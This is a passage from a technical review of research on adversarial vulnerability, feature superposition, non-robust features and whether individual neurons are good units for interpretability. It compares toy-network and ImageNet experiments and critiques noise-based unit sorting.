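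In a real network, rotating the axes just before a ReLU changes what the network computes, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. There is therefore some reason to expect training to align features with units, but how far it does so is an empirical question.

### More features than units

A second rotation can always undo the first. No rotation helps if the layer has more features than units, because the features then have to share. Under superposition, each feature has its own direction in the layer, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

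v_j · h = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i),

where h is the layer's activation, a_i is the strength of feature i, and v_i is its direction. The sum is the interference. It stays small on ordinary images, which activate few features at a time.

An attacker can exploit the overlap between features. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to its reading. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the reading typically shifts by only 0.14, so injected noise would give little warning. Because the weakness comes from the overlaps, none of the 50 features needs to be brittle or misleading on its own, and there may be no brittle unit to remove.

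Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a small network trained to reconstruct 100 features after compressing them into 20 units. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since rarely active features can share units with little interference. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and interference in the non-robust networks was about twice that in the robust ones.

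The amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable a network was. Vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. These are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The reconstructions were better for the more robust versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer ways would probably also be easier to reconstruct. Nobody can yet control superposition in a real network, so the experiment shows at most that robustness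 affects superposition, not that superposition affects robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues predicted the most damaging attack on a linear network that passes class evidence through a narrow layer. It changes each input in proportion to that input's overlap with the difference between the two competing classes. The changes PGD found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Attacks on vision transformers with a built-in narrow layer also had the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

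They also point out that ResNet-18 has only 512 dimensions for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the classes alone have to overlap. The VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 has 512 channels for ten classes, so each class could have its own channels, but the features used to recognize the classes, such as ears, wheels and textures, may still have to share.

### Seventy features built to be brittle

In August 2026, Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the same kind of toy network to study which features adversarial training removes. This time, the robust features were known in advance. Of the 100 features, 30 were robust and 70 were non-robust. The two groups differed in strength because Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2.

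The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained network dropped none, so it could represent all 100 features.

The result is clean partly because of how Elimadi built the features. The attack can change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, that is a change of about 1, which is five times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. A robust feature can reach 6. Leaving out a non-robust feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, while leaving out a robust one can add up to 36. Dropping the non-robust features would therefore add little to the network's error and could make the attack much less effective.

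Brittle features in photographs needn't be faint in this way, and they help to predict a class, whereas the toy network has no classes and only reconstructs its input. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy network is far from a real classifier and that the results are sensitive to the chosen strengths. The interference measurements are harder to rely on, because the printed formula compares the 20 hidden units with each other when it should compare the 100 features.

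Kim and colleagues sort the units of an adversarially trained network, so less superposition would make their task easier. But the training must also leave some brittle features, or the non-robust set would contain none. Their VGG-16 still loses 44% of its accuracy under PGD, so plenty of brittleness remains after training.

### Whether non-robust features are real

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images seemed to show that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Critics soon found a possible leak. An attack that makes a network classify an airplane as a dog might add a faint trace of a real dog, and a new network trained on the altered image could learn from that trace.

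In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran offered a counterexample by building adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. Networks trained on these examples, with the attacker's labels, learned almost nothing that worked on ordinary images. The attacks exploited quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and replied that their thesis needed only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. So the dispute is mainly about how much useful features and network quirks each contribute.

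Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of ordinary patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These details predict the class, but a small change can disturb them. Non-robust features could instead be dataset artifacts, which predict the label but have nothing to do with what a dog looks like.

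To tell the two apart, they followed the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues and trained classifiers on images in which only non-robust features were useful. They then made test images in which only robust features were useful. For each original image, they picked another image at random and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented it like the original. A classifier that relied only on artifacts should do no better than chance on these test images.

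The leak could raise its accuracy, so Springer and colleagues added a stricter control. They changed each class into another fixed class, for example every dog into a "cat". Any robust evidence left in the training images then pointed to the wrong class, so relying on it would lower test accuracy.

| Test images from adversarially trained networks | Chance | Non-robust features only | Stricter control |
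|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9 (nine animal classes) | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ImageNet-9 results are good evidence for entanglement, while the CIFAR-10 control is barely above chance. All of these figures are far below the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images, which was 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% on ImageNet-9 for the first kind of classifier. Entangled details can therefore explain only part of what non-robust features do.

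Features that appear together in a photograph may still be detected by separate channels in the network. If one channel detects whiskers and another detects the whole face, a mask could separate them. But if a single channel responds to the face partly through its whiskers, "robust" and "brittle" describe two parts of that channel's response.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, where they argued that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one style of training. Non-robust features that helped ordinary classifiers were of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of images. Robust features carried over much better. They also found that ordinary training on images containing only robust features left networks largely vulnerable to AutoAttack, so removing brittle patterns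 from the data was not enough to make a network robust.

Superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment. According to Gorton and Lewis, an attack towards "dog" activates a combination of useful features that overlap with "dog", and a new network with similar overlaps can learn from that combination. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between their small networks 5% of the time when the feature arrangements differed and 98% when they were nearly alike. If this is the main mechanism in real classifiers, looking for brittle units is a mistake, because the brittleness comes from relations between units.

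### The case for single neurons

Anthropic (2023) called neurons an unnatural unit for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. Its best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several researchers have since argued that this view was too pessimistic.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks one of the model's neurons detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain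 unexplained.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

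That is encouraging for a ranking fitted to one input, which only requires each unit to do one thing at a time. Ranking units over a whole dataset is harder, because the ranking averages over everything a unit does on different inputs.

Two other papers support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, that most neurons in a larger Qwen model have one dominant role, though some mix several. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

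This sparsity may not hold as well elsewhere. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. However, these counts measure how many neurons an explanation has to cover, and a neuron can still have a single clear role when that number is very large.

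The findings also raise a problem for noise tuning. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. When a neuron is only weakly active, moderate noise may hardly test its main role, while strong noise may trigger that role on an input where it doesn't belong. Gaussian noise also pushes the activation both up and down, so one σ has to cover two extremes that can have different effects.

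Where in the network the noise goes also matters. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression of this kind in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in the neurons inside the layers. Linsefors argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise, and that saving space matters more in the residual stream. On this view, the BERT version of IBA adds noise in the less favourable place, because it works on the token vectors between layers.

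The evidence is mixed on whether the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer are the right units to sort. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but after architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. VGG-16 dates from the same year as InceptionV1 and lacks most of those improvements. Adversarial training may compensate, since it tends to make neurons easier to interpret. Even a channel with one clear meaning can be brittle. A channel that detects only whiskers would avoid the rotation problem, but an attacker might still erase the whiskers.

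### Pictures made from non-robust units

Kim and colleagues also made pictures from the two sets using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it strongly produces a chosen internal response. The pictures from the non-robust units resembled the classes that attacks led the model to predict, and Kim and colleagues concluded that both sets carry "human-perceptible semantic information by themselves". This contradicts the common description of non-robust features as unintelligible, but it would fit the whiskers-and-noses account of Springer and colleagues.

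Such a picture shows that an image that looks meaningful to a person can activate these units. It does not show that the original photograph contained the pattern, or that an attack uses it. An attack can change the same units with something that looks like static.

The pictures may look meaningful because of the network itself. If adversarial training makes a network's features more interpretable in general, a picture from any large group of its channels might resemble an animal or a vehicle. We need to compare these pictures with ones from random masks of the same size. A network with random weights would provide a further check, because whatever its pictures seem to show cannot have come from training.

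The picture's resemblance to the attacker's class also adds little independent evidence, because the units left out of the robust mask tend to favour a rival class anyway. If those units predict "frog", a picture made from them should look somewhat like a frog.

People also have to interpret the pictures, and their interpretations can differ widely. For years, researchers saw two unrelated objects in the cat-and-car neuron, but Cammarata now sees one shape. A fairer test would mix pictures from robust, non-robust and random sets, hide the labels, and ask people to name the class in each. If people did no better with the non-robust pictures than with the random ones, the sorting would have added nothing to what the pictures show.

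### Noise on learned directions

If units are the wrong thing to sort, we could tune noise along learned directions, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. The methods from VIBNet to IBCircuit add noise to pixels, units, tokens, attention heads or connections, not to sparse-autoencoder features. Murphy's trained bottlenecks come closest, because each one learns the code it adds noise to.

The change to the noise rule is small. With f_i as the direction of feature i, the noisy activation becomes

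h + Σ over i of σ_i · ε_i · f_i.

In the two-unit example, noise along u and v still gives 1.27 and 0.42, whatever the rotation. Those directions are hard to find, and with superposition they overlap. If 50 directions each overlap by 0.1 with a target feature and each receives noise of variance 1, they add a variance of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the target's reading. A feature's measured tolerance would then depend on the noise in every direction that overlaps with it.

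The information loss of Kim and colleagues also works poorly for sparse features. Most of these features are zero throughout a given photograph, so their inherent variation within it is zero and the loss is infinite. Measuring the variation over many photographs avoids this but changes what the threshold means. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and whatever it misses would pass through without its own noise.

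Learned directions may not have fixed meanings either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Small and large noise along the same direction can therefore disturb different things, in which case a single tolerated noise level would describe the direction no better than it describes a unit. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. All these vectors were optimised to behave this way, so they don't show how common the problem is.
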